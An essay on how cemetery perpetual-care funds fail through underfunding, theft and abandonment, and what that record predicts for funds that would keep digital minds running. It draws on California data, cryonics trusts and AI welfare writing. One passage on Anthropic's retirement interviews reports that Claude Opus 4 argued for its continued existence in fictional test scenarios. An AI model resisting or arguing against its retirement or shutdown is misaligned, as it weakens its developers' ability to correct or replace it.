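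Conservatorships are also a poor measure of failure, because some operators have handed over their funds voluntarily to save the cost of an audit. Licence revocations don't measure it well either. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions reported that the Bureau revoked 35 licences and accepted the surrender of eight over five years. But these 43 cases cover all 14 kinds of licence the Bureau issues, held by more than 11,000 people and businesses, including 4,563 cemetery salespeople. They are also disciplinary cases, so an operator who asks to cancel a licence, as Lincoln's did, probably isn't counted.

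The Bureau's 2024 review coincidentally also describes 43 licensed cemeteries as underfunded with few spaces left to sell, though elsewhere it gives 42, as the 2017 study did. A steady loss of four cemeteries a year would make sense if all of these closed within about ten years. The Bureau expects more abandoned or unlicensed cemeteries over the next five to ten years but gave no number.

### Underfunding, theft and abandonment

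These three problems are easy to run together, and their frequencies are very different.

| Problem among California's licensed cemeteries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fund too small for long-run upkeep (2017 study) | 159 of 180 | 88% |
| Fund too small and catching up is unlikely (2017 study) | 42 of 180 | 23% |
| Citation for poor maintenance in an average year | At most 8 of 192 | 4% |
| Formal discipline that included poor maintenance, over five years | 3 of 192 | 2% |
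| Care money known to have been diverted, 2019 to 2026 | At least 4 of 193 | 2% |
| Licence lost without a successor, 2019 to 2026 | About 6 of 193 | 3% |

Most underfunded cemeteries are therefore still open and presumably still mown. The Bureau inspects cemeteries every year but issued an average of only eight citations a year that mentioned maintenance. Citations understate the problem, since an operator normally gets a warning letter first. But even if the Bureau warned ten cemeteries for each one it cited, fewer than half of all cemeteries would have received a warning in a given year, though 88 percent had weak funds.

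A complaint isn't proof of failure either. The Bureau received one about Pierce Brothers Valhalla Memorial Park, a cemetery of more than 100 acres in the Los Angeles area, and sent the cemetery a warning letter. After the complainant objected, the Bureau reopened the case, decided that the cemetery was taking the necessary steps, and closed the case again in June 2018. Drought had encouraged gophers, which the cemetery could not freely poison so close to houses. It assigned a crew to clear dirt from the markers and sent families a mowing schedule. Visitors could have seen buried headstones even though the cemetery was spending money on upkeep.

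Most of the known failures did not happen because a fund ran out of money. Lincoln's operator stopped because of health problems, though its fund may also have been weak. Mount Tamalpais and its three sister cemeteries still had about $52 million after their owner diverted money. The 2017 study gives reason to expect closures at full cemeteries whose income can't pay for mowing, but most of these have yet to happen.

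Theft is the hardest of the three to count. The four funds the Bureau seized hold a little over 2 percent of the $2.3 billion in California's care funds, and the owner diverted only part of their money. In Michigan, Clayton Smart controlled about 31 percent of the state's cemetery trust money. A state can go decades with little theft and then lose a large share of its care money in one sale, so an average yearly loss would be a poor guide to future losses in either state.

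### What the counts miss

The evidence is selective in both directions. Reporters and prosecutors write about cemeteries where something has gone wrong, while a cemetery that has paid its mowing crew for 80 years without trouble produces hardly any documents, so reading only the reported cases would lead someone to overestimate how often funds fail.

On the other hand, any count for recent years is incomplete because some thefts won't have been discovered yet. Some of the thefts described earlier went undetected for five to eight years, so one that began in 2024 might not come to light until the early 2030s. Complaints to the Bureau can't show how many thefts are missing from the count, because they also cover funeral homes, crematories and everyone else it licenses. The Bureau received an average of 876 complaints a year in the five years to June 2023, up from about 646 in the three years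 before.

The list of licensed cemeteries is also biased, because it omits cemeteries that have lost their licences. The Bureau stops inspecting and citing those cemeteries, so the maintenance statistics exclude the worst-maintained ones. Much of the data that the California Legislature requires by 2028 will have the same gap, because an abandoned cemetery has no licensed operator to file the report. The Bureau could add those cemeteries from the records it takes over as conservator.

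Many more cemeteries are unlicensed, and no regulator counts them. The Bureau estimated that California has "hundreds, if not thousands" of cemeteries in all. It doesn't regulate religious or public ones, or private cemeteries of under ten acres that predate 1939 and have no care fund. If there are 1,000, the rates above describe fewer than a fifth of them. The small, old private cemeteries have no care fund that could be stolen, but they may be the most likely to become overgrown.

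Outside California, New York's auditors thought that all 71 cemeteries they visited looked well maintained. That is reassuring, but they visited each cemetery only once. Even if they had picked the 71 at random from the 1,745 that the state oversees, up to about 4 percent of the total, or roughly 70 cemeteries, could still have been neglected.

### Why most cemeteries are still mown

Most cemeteries stay maintained because they still have customers. California's Cemetery and Funeral Bureau wrote that most of the state's licensed cemeteries are open for burials. The care funds in an earlier Bureau study earned $41.3 million in 2016, while upkeep cost about $117.5 million. The cemeteries paid the remaining 65% or so from other money, mainly sales and burial charges.

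The low failure rate so far is therefore weak evidence that care funds work, because few have yet had to pay for upkeep without help from new sales. The 21 California cemeteries whose income already covers the care of their sold spaces come closest to managing this, but they are only 12 percent of those studied. Cemeteries that have lasted without relying on new sales, or can expect to, depend on a very large endowment, on taxes or on a commitment to provide care for only a limited time.

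### Green-Wood and the large endowment

Green-Wood in Brooklyn has been burying people since 1840 and still maintains its 478 acres. Based on California's costs, it would need roughly $210 million in capital to do so from investments alone. This estimate uses the 2017 study's long-run upkeep cost, about $14.80 a space in 2024 prices, which comes to $8.4 million a year for Green-Wood's 570,000 dead, and assumes a 4 percent payout. Using the study's cost per acre instead gives about $265 million.

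Both figures are crude. Many of Green-Wood's dead share a lot, which lowers the cost per person, but Brooklyn wages and nineteenth-century monuments raise it. The right comparison is with Green-Wood's permanent maintenance fund, because the cemetery's total assets would also include buildings and money donated for particular projects. Richard Moylan spent more than 20 years planning for when Green-Wood would run out of space, which suggests that sales still mattered to its budget.

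Green-Wood can charge more for a grave than a rural cemetery can because the land around it is expensive. New York requires at least 10 percent of a grave's price to go into the permanent fund. If a grave sells for $20,000, the $2,000 deposit earns $80 a year at 4 percent. At California's average cost, that maintains about five graves, so each late sale can help pay for four older graves whose buyers deposited little or nothing. The deposit on a $600 grave in a small town earns $2.40 a year, which wouldn't maintain even that grave.

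Green-Wood also attracts money from people who don't want a grave there. It became a National Historic Landmark in 2006, and an associated charity, the Green-Wood Historic Fund, raises money for its monuments and public programmes. Green-Wood can sell tours and ask for donations because it has famous burials and a view of New York harbour, and a cemetery with neither will find this hard to copy.

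Size and strict law don't fully explain which cemeteries stay maintained. Lutheran All Faiths in Queens has almost as many dead and follows the same New York rules, but its former leaders had to return about $1.67 million. Even a large endowment needs a competent, honest board for as long as the cemetery has promised care. A bad market can also shrink it. If a $210 million fund fell by a quarter, a 4 percent payout would drop from $8.4 million to $6.3 million, while the grounds would need as much maintenance as before.

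### Cemeteries that taxpayers support

California has 256 public cemetery districts, more than it has licensed private cemeteries. A district can rely partly on local taxes, so it doesn't need a fund large enough to pay for upkeep forever. Maintaining a 20-acre cemetery to the average Californian standard costs about $340,000 a year. A private fund would need $8.5 million to earn that at a 4 percent return, while a district with 10,000 households could raise it by collecting $34 a year from each.

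This model needs enough taxpayers who are willing to pay. If the population halves, the bill per household doubles, and the people who remain may have no relatives in the cemetery. Proposition 218 also lets voters or property owners reject most increases.

The California Special Districts Association also told the Legislature that a district may not charge more than the reasonable cost of its service. This protects taxpayers, but it keeps a district's revenue close to its current spending and makes it hard to save for a new water system or a large tree-clearing bill. Santa Margarita's worn paving and faulty water system are problems one would expect from this limit. Underfunding in a public cemetery usually leads only to longer grass and postponed repairs, because the owner still exists and has some income.

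Outright abandonment is much less likely for publicly owned cemeteries, because when a local government dissolves, another usually takes over its duties. Public ownership doesn't prevent bad management, though. In 2010 the Army's inspector general found more than 200 unmarked or wrongly marked graves at Arlington National Cemetery, which is federally funded.

### Graves for a fixed term

German cemeteries mostly avoid promising perpetual care. A family normally acquires the right to use a grave for a fixed period, often 20 to 30 years, under rules that vary by state and cemetery. The family tends the grave or pays a gardener to do it, and the cemetery, usually run by a town or a church, maintains the paths and trees. When the term ends, the family can usually renew the right to a plot it chose. The simplest single graves, which the cemetery allots in rows, generally can't be renewed. Once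 the right expires, the cemetery can clear the grave and reuse the space.

The term limits how far ahead anyone has to predict costs and investment returns. The next table shows the capital needed to maintain a grave if upkeep costs $11.34 a year, the California estimate, and rises with inflation.

| Return above inflation | Capital for 25 years of care | Capital for permanent care |
|---|---|---|
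| 4% | $177 | $284 |
| 2% | $221 | $567 |

When investment returns halve, permanent care needs twice as much capital, but 25 years of care needs only a quarter more. A town that charged too little can also raise its price at the next renewal, whereas an American cemetery can't ask a family that paid in 1961 for more money. And because graves return to the town's cemetery, it need never run out of graves to sell.

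The system relies on steady demand for graves. Cremation is now the usual choice in Germany and urns take up little room, so many cemeteries have more land than they need. Gaps open up between the remaining graves, and fewer families share the cost of the paths. Raising fees to make up the difference gives families a reason to choose something cheaper. Towns can then add tax money or close part of the grounds, but they usually can't close a part until the last grave terms there run out.

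Families also bear a risk, because they lose the grave if nobody renews the lease, even if a grandchild abroad would have paid. Jewish and Muslim tradition calls for leaving the dead undisturbed, so many families find a short lease unacceptable. American cemeteries couldn't easily apply leases to existing graves, because buyers paid for a right without an end date.

Germany does keep some graves permanently, at public expense. Federal law protects the graves of war dead indefinitely, and since 1957 the federal and state governments have shared the cost of looking after Jewish cemeteries whose communities the Nazis destroyed.

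## How funding a digital mind differs from funding a grave

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that anyone who creates an AI must consider its welfare if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. They apply this duty to both the original developer and whoever starts up a particular copy.

They recommend storing AIs more than keeping them running. They would like a developer that shuts down one of its most advanced AIs to save its full state permanently, so that people could later revive it and give it a better existence. If that costs too much, the developer should keep whatever it would need to rebuild the state exactly, such as the trained model, the training data and the users' keystrokes. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the AI's running budget on storage, or $10,000 for a system that cost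 $10 million to run. They offered these suggestions "very tentatively" and thought it too early to call for regulation.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, come closer to an argument for upkeep. They imagine a robot with human-level intelligence and feelings that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The owner might say that the robot has nothing to resent, because nobody would have built it if they had known they would have to pay forever.

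Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so they can buy a boat. The couple wouldn't have had a child either if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse them. On this view, creating a human-like AI is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child, and the creator accepts "the burden of supporting it". Anyone who buys or adopts the AI accepts a similar burden.

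The comparison with a child doesn't quite justify a perpetual fund, because parents can expect their children to become independent. Schwitzgebel and Garza would also let a creator send the AI out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. A mind that can earn enough to pay for its own electricity needs help getting started more than it needs an endowment. In the boat example nobody else can easily take the child, so a creator could presumably also meet the duty by handing the AI to a willing keeper. The argument for permanent funding is strongest for a mind that can't support itself and has no one else to look after it.

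Simpler minds may fit that description better. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) write in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that creators of artificial life may have duties like those of a pet owner or a parent. A pet owner's duty ends when the animal dies, but software doesn't die of old age.

All of this depends on such minds existing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that AI systems with moral status are a realistic possibility in the near future, and that companies should already be taking reasonable precautions.

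The work reviewed from 2025 and 2026 contains no detailed proposal for a fund, bond or legal mandate to keep a digital mind running, though one may exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the welfare and legal rights of digital beings as open questions. The nearest alternative is a 2024 proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, described in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), to give AI systems economic rights like those of a corporation, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. A mind with those rights could pay its own bills, so it might never need a perpetual-care fund.

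### What developers have promised

The clearest promise from a developer is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it will keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run the model again. The promise also covers any model that Anthropic uses significantly within the company from then on.

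Anthropic gave several reasons, including safety, research and the wishes of users who are attached to a particular model. It described the models' possible welfare as the most speculative reason. It also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences, but does not commit to acting on them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that much more remained to be done on access to old models.

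Anthropic promised to store its models, which is much cheaper than running them, and called preservation a "low-cost first step". The cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

The company has made one exception so far. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

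A developer could also restart a stored model from time to time. In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader thought this would cost almost as much as running the model full-time. Another replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would take very little computing unless the old software was hard to set up. The second reader is probably right about the computing. If a mind cost $10,000 a year to run continuously, running it one day a month would cost about $330, plus the cost of keeping a working setup.

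However, the weights may not be the whole mind. Bostrom and Shulman wanted developers to save the state of each running copy when it ended, because each copy has its own history. If what matters morally is a particular copy and what it remembers, saving the weights preserves only the starting point that all the copies share.

Anthropic's announcement does not mention a trust or any dedicated money, and it names nobody to take the weights if the company closes. Storage is cheap, so the promise to keep the weights is easy to honor while Anthropic is solvent. But the minimum term ends when the company does, and one of the main reasons for having a care fund is to keep paying for care after the operator is gone.

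### What a missed payment does

When a cemetery runs short of money for a year, the grass grows and a crew can cut it later. Some damage is permanent, such as the loss of Pershing's plot books, but the graves survive most neglect.

An operator short of money can save a digital mind's state and switch it off. Whether that harms the mind is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman compare restarting a faithful software copy of a human brain to waking from a coma. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) leaves open what it would mean morally to turn such a system off temporarily. Even if the pause is harmless, a mind that wakes after fifty years may find that everybody it knew has died. A few missed storage bills could also lead to the deletion of the last copy, which can't be undone.

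A cemetery that can pay for only 40 percent of its upkeep is shabby all year, but a digital mind with the same shortfall might run at 40 percent of its normal speed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a slower computation produces the same experience over a longer time. On that view, the mind would lose only its pace relative to the outside world, which would seem to move two and a half times as fast. Running slower saves money only if the cost falls with the speed, and slowing a computer doesn't make staff and security much cheaper.

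Neglected storage is also harder to see than an overgrown cemetery. Disks fail, and old files may need software that no longer works on new machines. People might not notice the damage until they tried to restart the mind.

### Who can complain or sue

A running digital mind could report a theft from its fund, which the people buried in a cemetery can't do. It might notice that it was getting less computing time and tell its friends, its trustee or a journalist. It can't complain once the operator has switched it off, so the warning would have to come before the fund failed.

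*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights. It also raises the possibility that some minds won't care about being switched off. Those minds may not need a perpetual fund, but outsiders could find it very hard to distinguish them from minds whose developers trained them to say they don't care, which might need one.

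Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Claude Opus 3 said it was "at peace", though it hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic warned that the interview context can bias the answers. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, especially worry that someone will build human-like AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators.

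Even if a digital mind complained, it would have trouble suing. Idaho and Utah have laws that deny AI legal personhood. Bostrom and Shulman point out that existing AI systems depend on human advocates, as infants and most animals do. Cemetery plot owners can at least write to a regulator that oversees care funds, but digital minds have no equivalent office.

### Moving to another provider

A family can't easily move a grave when the operator gives up, and nobody can move a whole cemetery. At Lincoln and Mount Tamalpais, the only remedy was to find a new operator for the same land.

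A digital mind is information, so an operator could send it to a better-funded provider without moving any hardware. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in surviving and, with its consent, need not be objectionable. This could be the greatest advantage a digital mind has over a grave, because its care could continue after an operator collapsed.

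The developer may refuse to hand over the mind, though. The weights of a commercial model are valuable property, and a bankrupt company's creditors would probably want to sell them to the highest bidder. A new keeper could also make extra copies or mistreat the mind out of sight. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy involving digital minds can amount to kidnapping.

Copying creates a funding problem that cemeteries don't have. Each new grave normally comes with a new deposit, but copying a mind adds running costs without adding money to the fund. If a fund pays $10,000 a year for one mind and someone makes a second copy, each gets $5,000. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe an extreme case in which an AI splits into a million people, each of whom claims a government benefit, and then merges again. A fund would have to state which copies it pays for.

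### How the costs change

Mowing costs tend to rise with wages and prices, while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen for decades. The same mind might therefore become cheaper to run each year. The next table shows how much money a fund would need if running the mind cost $10,000 in the first year and the fund returned 6 percent a year before inflation.

| Yearly change in the running cost | Capital needed |
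|---|---|
| Rises 2%, like a typical cemetery cost | $250,000 |
| Stays the same | $167,000 |
| Falls 10% | $62,500 |

On the most favourable assumption, a perpetual fund for a digital mind needs only a quarter of the capital that a cemetery with the same first-year cost would need. But it would be easy to get the amount badly wrong. If a founder deposited $62,500 and the cost stayed at $10,000 a year, the fund would be empty after about eight years.

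Several of the costs of running a digital mind might not fall over time. The operator has to replace the hardware every few years, pay for electricity and security, and adapt old software to new machines. An unusual model can't share these costs with many others, which is one reason Anthropic's costs grow with the number of models it serves. The mind might also want more memory or company as it gets older, whereas the amount of mowing a grave needs stays roughly the same.

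### Why the public might step in

Local governments take over cemeteries partly because neglect affects the living. Overgrown grounds can catch fire and attract thieves, and the families who visit can vote. An idle server doesn't cause these problems for its neighbours, so there may be little pressure on a government to pay unless people believe that the mind matters or feel attached to it. Opus 3 remains available partly because users were fond of it, much as Green-Wood can raise donations from people who admire it.

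The public could even have a reason to object. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that any moral consideration of AI must count the energy, water and minerals it consumes. A taxpayer may accept paying a few hundred dollars a year for storage but refuse to pay for a data centre.

A government might have stronger reasons to take custody of an abandoned mind than to keep it running. A stolen copy of a capable AI could be dangerous, so the state might want to secure it, and storing it would be enough for that. Keeping the mind running for its own sake would need something more like the child-protection service that Bostrom and Shulman envisage for digital minds.

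### The bodies at Chatsworth

The closest precedent for a fund that preserves minds comes from cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The bodies need regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen, and the damage from a lapse can't be undone. A frozen body is more like a stored digital mind than a running one.

Perry (1992) wrote a history of early cryonics failures for the magazine of Alcor, the Arizona organisation that now stores more than a hundred people. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, bought an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Relatives were supposed to pay for the upkeep. In May 1970 he lowered a capsule with four bodies into the vault. He later said he had maintained the capsule for a year and a half after the relatives stopped paying. Perry concluded that Nelson quietly let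 the four bodies thaw by about the end of 1971.

A second capsule held three people, including an eight-year-old girl. Around mid-1974 it turned out to have been without nitrogen for a long time, yet Nelson testified that he kept refilling it for several more years. Two more bodies, including a six-year-old boy's, stayed frozen until April 1979. Nine people in all were lost at the site.

Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* gives a simpler account, in which the company went broke after five years and the nitrogen stopped. It reports that the relatives of three of the dead had paid a total of $31,294. A court later awarded nearly $1 million against Nelson and Joseph Klockgether, the mortician who had helped him. Klockgether's insurer paid $400,000. Nelson had no insurance and paid only his legal fees of about $18,000.

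Failures like Chatsworth were common at the time. Of 17 documented freezings up to 1973, 16 failed. Most of the organisations involved relied on relatives to keep paying, and the relatives lost interest or ran out of money. One man's son stopped paying when he moved to Australia.

The exception was James Bedford, frozen in 1967, whose son moved him between several storage sites for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor. Like Bedford's body, a digital mind would need somebody willing to move it.

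Lack of money did not cause every failure. One man stored the bodies of his wife and another woman in a capsule in a New Jersey vault and checked it only every seven weeks. In 1978 rough handling of the iced-up lid damaged the insulation, and further leaks let the bodies decompose. A cryonicist who helped remove them in 1980 blamed a "lack of sense".

Perry also reports that when money ran out for several people, committed cryonicists preserved only their heads, which cost less to store. None of the failures he lists was a head-only case. Moving a digital mind from running to storage would be a similar way to save money, and probably a less drastic one, since the mind could restart intact.

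### Alcor's patient-care trusts

Alcor replaced payments by relatives with one large payment, usually from life insurance, when a person dies. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* explains that part of this money goes into a common fund that pays for nitrogen, rent and other continuing costs. The fund approached $1 million in 1991. Alcor's board worried that someone could take the money by suing Alcor, or that Alcor would spend it in a bad year, so the board set up a separate trust in 1997 and made it irrevocable in 1999.

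Alcor later moved most of the investments into a second trust with its own tax status. The two trusts held $17.98 million at the end of 2019. The second trust's investment account fell 13 percent in 2022, from $18.86 million to $16.43 million. Smithsonian magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* counted 199 people in Alcor's care at around that time. The account therefore held roughly $83,000 per person, which would pay about $3,300 a year at 4 percent. By comparison, California's care funds held about $145 a space in 2016. ProPublica's *Alcor Endowment Tr Supporting Organization* lists another $11.1 million in assets in 2024, but that endowment is separate from the patient-care money.

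Under the agreement Alcor (1997) drew up for the first trust, Alcor pays for the care and sends the trust an itemised bill. The five trustees can refuse individual items, and an arbitrator settles disputes. All five must have signed up to be frozen themselves, none may work for Alcor, and at least three must be relatives or close companions of someone already in storage. The trustees can fund revival research only from income above 130 percent of the year's care costs. None of the cemetery rules described earlier requires a similar margin.

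The patients are legally dead, so they can't be the trust's beneficiaries. Alcor is the beneficiary instead, which means the organisation spending the money also has the right to enforce the trust. Alcor's board chooses the first trust's trustees, although removing one early takes a unanimous vote. The second trust's board chooses its own members, but three of the five must be Alcor directors.

The agreement has other weaknesses:

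- The trustees may spend principal. This would keep the nitrogen coming after a market crash, but repeated withdrawals could empty the fund.
- They may make investments that the law would normally consider improper for a trust, without being liable for them.
- The first trust can put up to 30 percent of its assets into property that Alcor uses. At the end of 2019 it owned almost all of the company that owns Alcor's building, a stake worth about $1 million. If Alcor failed, the trust would lose a tenant as well as its operator.
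- The first trust ends if Alcor disappears before it has become legally independent. The trustees must then look for another organisation to continue the care. If they can't find or create one, they may choose any lawful use for the money.

Moving most of the money to the second trust probably reduced the last of these risks. Alcor says it has never lost anyone in its care because relatives failed to pay. But its trusts have never had to operate without Alcor, as a sold-out cemetery's care fund must after its operator leaves.

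Some people also set up private trusts to provide for themselves after revival. In Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival*, the Florida estate planner Peggy Hoyt said that a trust needs an active beneficiary, so she often names relatives or the storage facility in the meantime. These trusts test the laws against perpetual trusts, from which Texas exempts its cemetery funds. Hoyt asks each client to define revival. Some would accept having their brain uploaded to a computer, so the beneficiary of their trust might one day be a digital mind.

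## What the cemetery record predicts for digital-mind funds

No known fund keeps a digital mind running, so we can only predict how one would fare from other kinds of funds. Most of the evidence comes from cemeteries, mostly in California. Digital minds may not exist yet, either. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* argues that present AI systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. The predictions therefore concern future systems whose running costs and wishes nobody can measure yet.

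The cemetery record is most useful for predicting how people behave when they manage money for someone who can't check on them, because a digital-mind fund would need the same kinds of trustee and operator. It is least useful for predicting costs, since the price of computing has little to do with the cost of maintaining a cemetery.

| Failure | Likelihood compared with a cemetery | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
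| Deposit too small | About the same, with bigger errors in both directions | Moderate |
| Payout loses value | Lower, if the trust allows a total-return payout | Moderate |
| Somebody takes the money | Higher, until someone supervises the funds | Fairly high |
| Operator disappears | Higher, but the harm depends on the handover | High that operators will fail, low on the harm |

### Deposits that are too small

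Cemetery deposits fell short because legislators and operators based them on the price of the grave or set them as a fixed sum, and for decades hardly anyone compared them with the cost of care. When California made that comparison, it found that 159 of 180 cemeteries were short.

The founder of a digital-mind fund would have better information than a cemetery buyer, because the operator of a digital mind gets a bill every month. If the mind costs $10,000 a year to run and the fund returns 4 percent after inflation, the fund needs $250,000. But a company that sold perpetual operation for a single payment could still win customers by quoting $110,000, and few founders would check the calculation, just as cemetery buyers rarely did.

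California cemeteries expected to make up for small deposits by collecting more from future buyers, and in the meantime they paid for upkeep out of sales. A fund for a single mind has no future buyers, so a shortfall would appear in the first year. An operator with a thousand minds could use new customers' money to support the older ones, but that would hide the shortfall until new customers stopped coming, as it does at cemeteries.

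### Payouts that lose value

Many care funds lost purchasing power because the law let them pay out only interest and dividends, so trustees bought bonds and operators spent the income as it arrived. The founder of a digital-mind fund can avoid this by writing a total-return payout into the trust from the start. California's cemeteries could not use this kind of payout until 2021.

A digital mind would be more exposed to bad markets in its early years, however. A cemetery can rely on sales for decades before it needs its fund, while a mind needs its full running costs covered from the start. If a $250,000 fund fell by a quarter in its first year, a 4 percent payout would drop from $10,000 to $7,500. Extra money at the start would help more against early losses than any payout rule.

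### Money that somebody takes

Most known thefts from care funds depended on the operator's control of the trust. That control can do serious harm even without a simple withdrawal, as the case over Mount Tamalpais and its three sister cemeteries shows. According to the Vallejo Sun's *Judge rules state can seize over $50M in assets*, the judge found that Buck Kamphausen, who controlled the cemeteries, and his partners had bought more than $1 million of uninsured gold with trust money, left funds in checking accounts and bought no stocks. The trusts also held at least 15 properties in Vallejo, including a department store that has been empty since a 2014 earthquake.

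The Bureau accused the partners in 2022 of filing financial reports years late, or not at all, for more than a decade. In June of that year, Kamphausen and a partner transferred the cemeteries to Evergreen Ministries, a nonprofit they ran with a local bishop, and later argued that the state had no authority over a religious organisation. The judge wrote that Evergreen did not appear to be a religious organisation. The owners fought the seizure until early 2025, almost three years after the accusation.

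An operator of digital minds would not need to set up a ministry to avoid supervision, because no regulator supervises such funds now. If one did, the operator might be able to move the minds and their accounts to another country within days. The operator could also bill for hours a mind didn't run. Nobody outside the data centre can easily tell whether a mind ran for 24 hours yesterday or for 15, whereas visitors to a cemetery can see uncut grass. These are inferences from a pattern that recurs throughout the cemetery cases, in which people took money when they controlled it and nobody independent was checking.

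The sums would be tempting too. A company that held $250,000 in trust for each of 1,000 minds would control $250 million. A dishonest buyer could pay for the company out of its trusts, as Clayton Smart did in Michigan.

Choosing a nonprofit operator would not remove the risk of theft. MPR News' *Former leader of St. Cloud cemetery accused of embezzling more than $350,000* (2026) reports on a civil complaint alleging that the former president of a nonprofit cemetery association in Minnesota stole from it between 2020 and 2024. He also faces a felony theft charge.

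### Operators that disappear

In the report on abandoned cemeteries that Craig and Thompson reproduced, California's Bureau wrote that cemeteries are forever but "the private corporations that operate them" may not be. Digital minds could likewise outlast the companies that run them, and technology companies seem likely to fail, merge or change their business more often than cemeteries do. California has recently lost about 0.45 percent of its licensed cemeteries a year, but there is no equivalent figure for companies that run digital minds.

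As an illustration, suppose 2 percent of such operators failed each year. An operator would have a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with about 80 percent for a Californian cemetery. But if a new operator successfully took over nine times out of ten, the mind would face a yearly risk of only 0.2 percent and have about a 90 percent chance of still running after 50 years. About 78 percent of handovers would have to succeed for the mind to be as safe as the cemetery. Nobody knows whether that many would, so the prediction depends on how well founders prepare for the operator's failure.

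### A mind with 44 percent coverage

California's care funds earned 44 percent of their estimated long-run upkeep in 2016. Suppose a digital mind has the same coverage. It costs $10,000 a year to run, the cost rises by 2 percent a year, and its $110,000 fund returns 6 percent. The fund can pay out $4,400 in the first year and raise the payment with inflation forever. The trustee then has three options:

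- **Run the mind for part of the year.** The money pays for 161 days, or a little over five months.
- **Run it slowly all year.** At 44 percent of full speed, the outside world would seem to move about 2.3 times as fast.
- **Run it at full speed and spend the principal.** The money runs out after about 15 years.

The last figure comes from a standard formula. If *c* is the coverage, *r* is the yearly return and *g* is the yearly rise in costs, the fund lasts ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*)) years. Here that is ln(0.56) ÷ ln(1.02 ÷ 1.06), or 15.1 years.

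A mind that runs for five months a year catches up with the full-speed mind in total running time after about 34 years. By then both have run for 15 years, but the part-time mind still has its fund. If interruptions do no harm, running part-time is better in the long run. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* treats the moral significance of a temporary switch-off as an open question, so a trustee could not be sure that interruptions are harmless.

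Some costs continue while the mind is off, and they can reverse the result. If storage, staff and idle hardware cost $3,000 of the $10,000 budget, only $1,400 of the payout is left for running the mind. That pays for 73 days a year, and the part-time mind needs about 75 years to catch up. If the fixed costs take more than 44 percent of the budget, the income can't pay to run the mind at all. A cemetery must also keep paying for insurance, but it can save money by cutting the grass less often.

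The next table shows how the return affects the same $110,000 fund.

| Yearly return | Running time on income alone | Years at full speed, spending principal |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6 months a year | 12.8 |
| 6% | 5.3 months a year | 15.1 |
| 8% | 7.9 months a year | 18.9 |

Higher returns make a large difference to a fund that keeps its principal and a modest one to a fund that spends it. A trustee who spends principal is mainly betting that running costs will fall before the money runs out.

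A trustee could also take a smaller risk by running the mind at full speed for five years and then deciding. If costs had risen as expected by then, the fund would be worth about $88,700, enough to run the mind for 3.9 months a year instead of 5.3. Most cemetery law forbids this choice without a court's permission.

### Three reasons the comparison might mislead

#### Computing gets cheaper

Falling computing costs could make a small deposit enough to keep a digital mind running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the chips needed for a fixed amount of computing cost a third less every year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does roughly 200 times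 as much computing.

The $110,000 fund would need much less help than that. If the mind's total cost fell by 3.1 percent a year, the fund could run it at full speed from the first day and never run out, because the yearly bill would shrink along with the principal. A fund that had to protect its principal would take about 16 years to reach full-time running under the same conditions. So protecting the principal, a rule that makes sense for graves, could keep a mind switched off for years when there was enough money to run it.

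Chips are only part of the cost, however. The figures in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cover the purchase price but not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. Suppose chips account for $6,000 of the mind's $10,000 a year and get a third cheaper every year, while the other $4,000 rises with inflation. Paying for the chips forever takes about $15,400, and paying for everything else takes $100,000. The fund would still be about $5,000 short, and whether it is large enough depends mostly on the costs other than chips. The real result could be better, because newer chips also use less electricity for the same work.

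A particular mind may also not benefit from much of the fall in AI prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates cheaper hardware from better algorithms, which reduce the operations needed to solve a given problem. A new model can use both. An old mind benefits from cheaper hardware, but engineers may be unable to give it a more efficient algorithm without changing who it is. That is an inference, and some software improvements would probably leave the mind unchanged.

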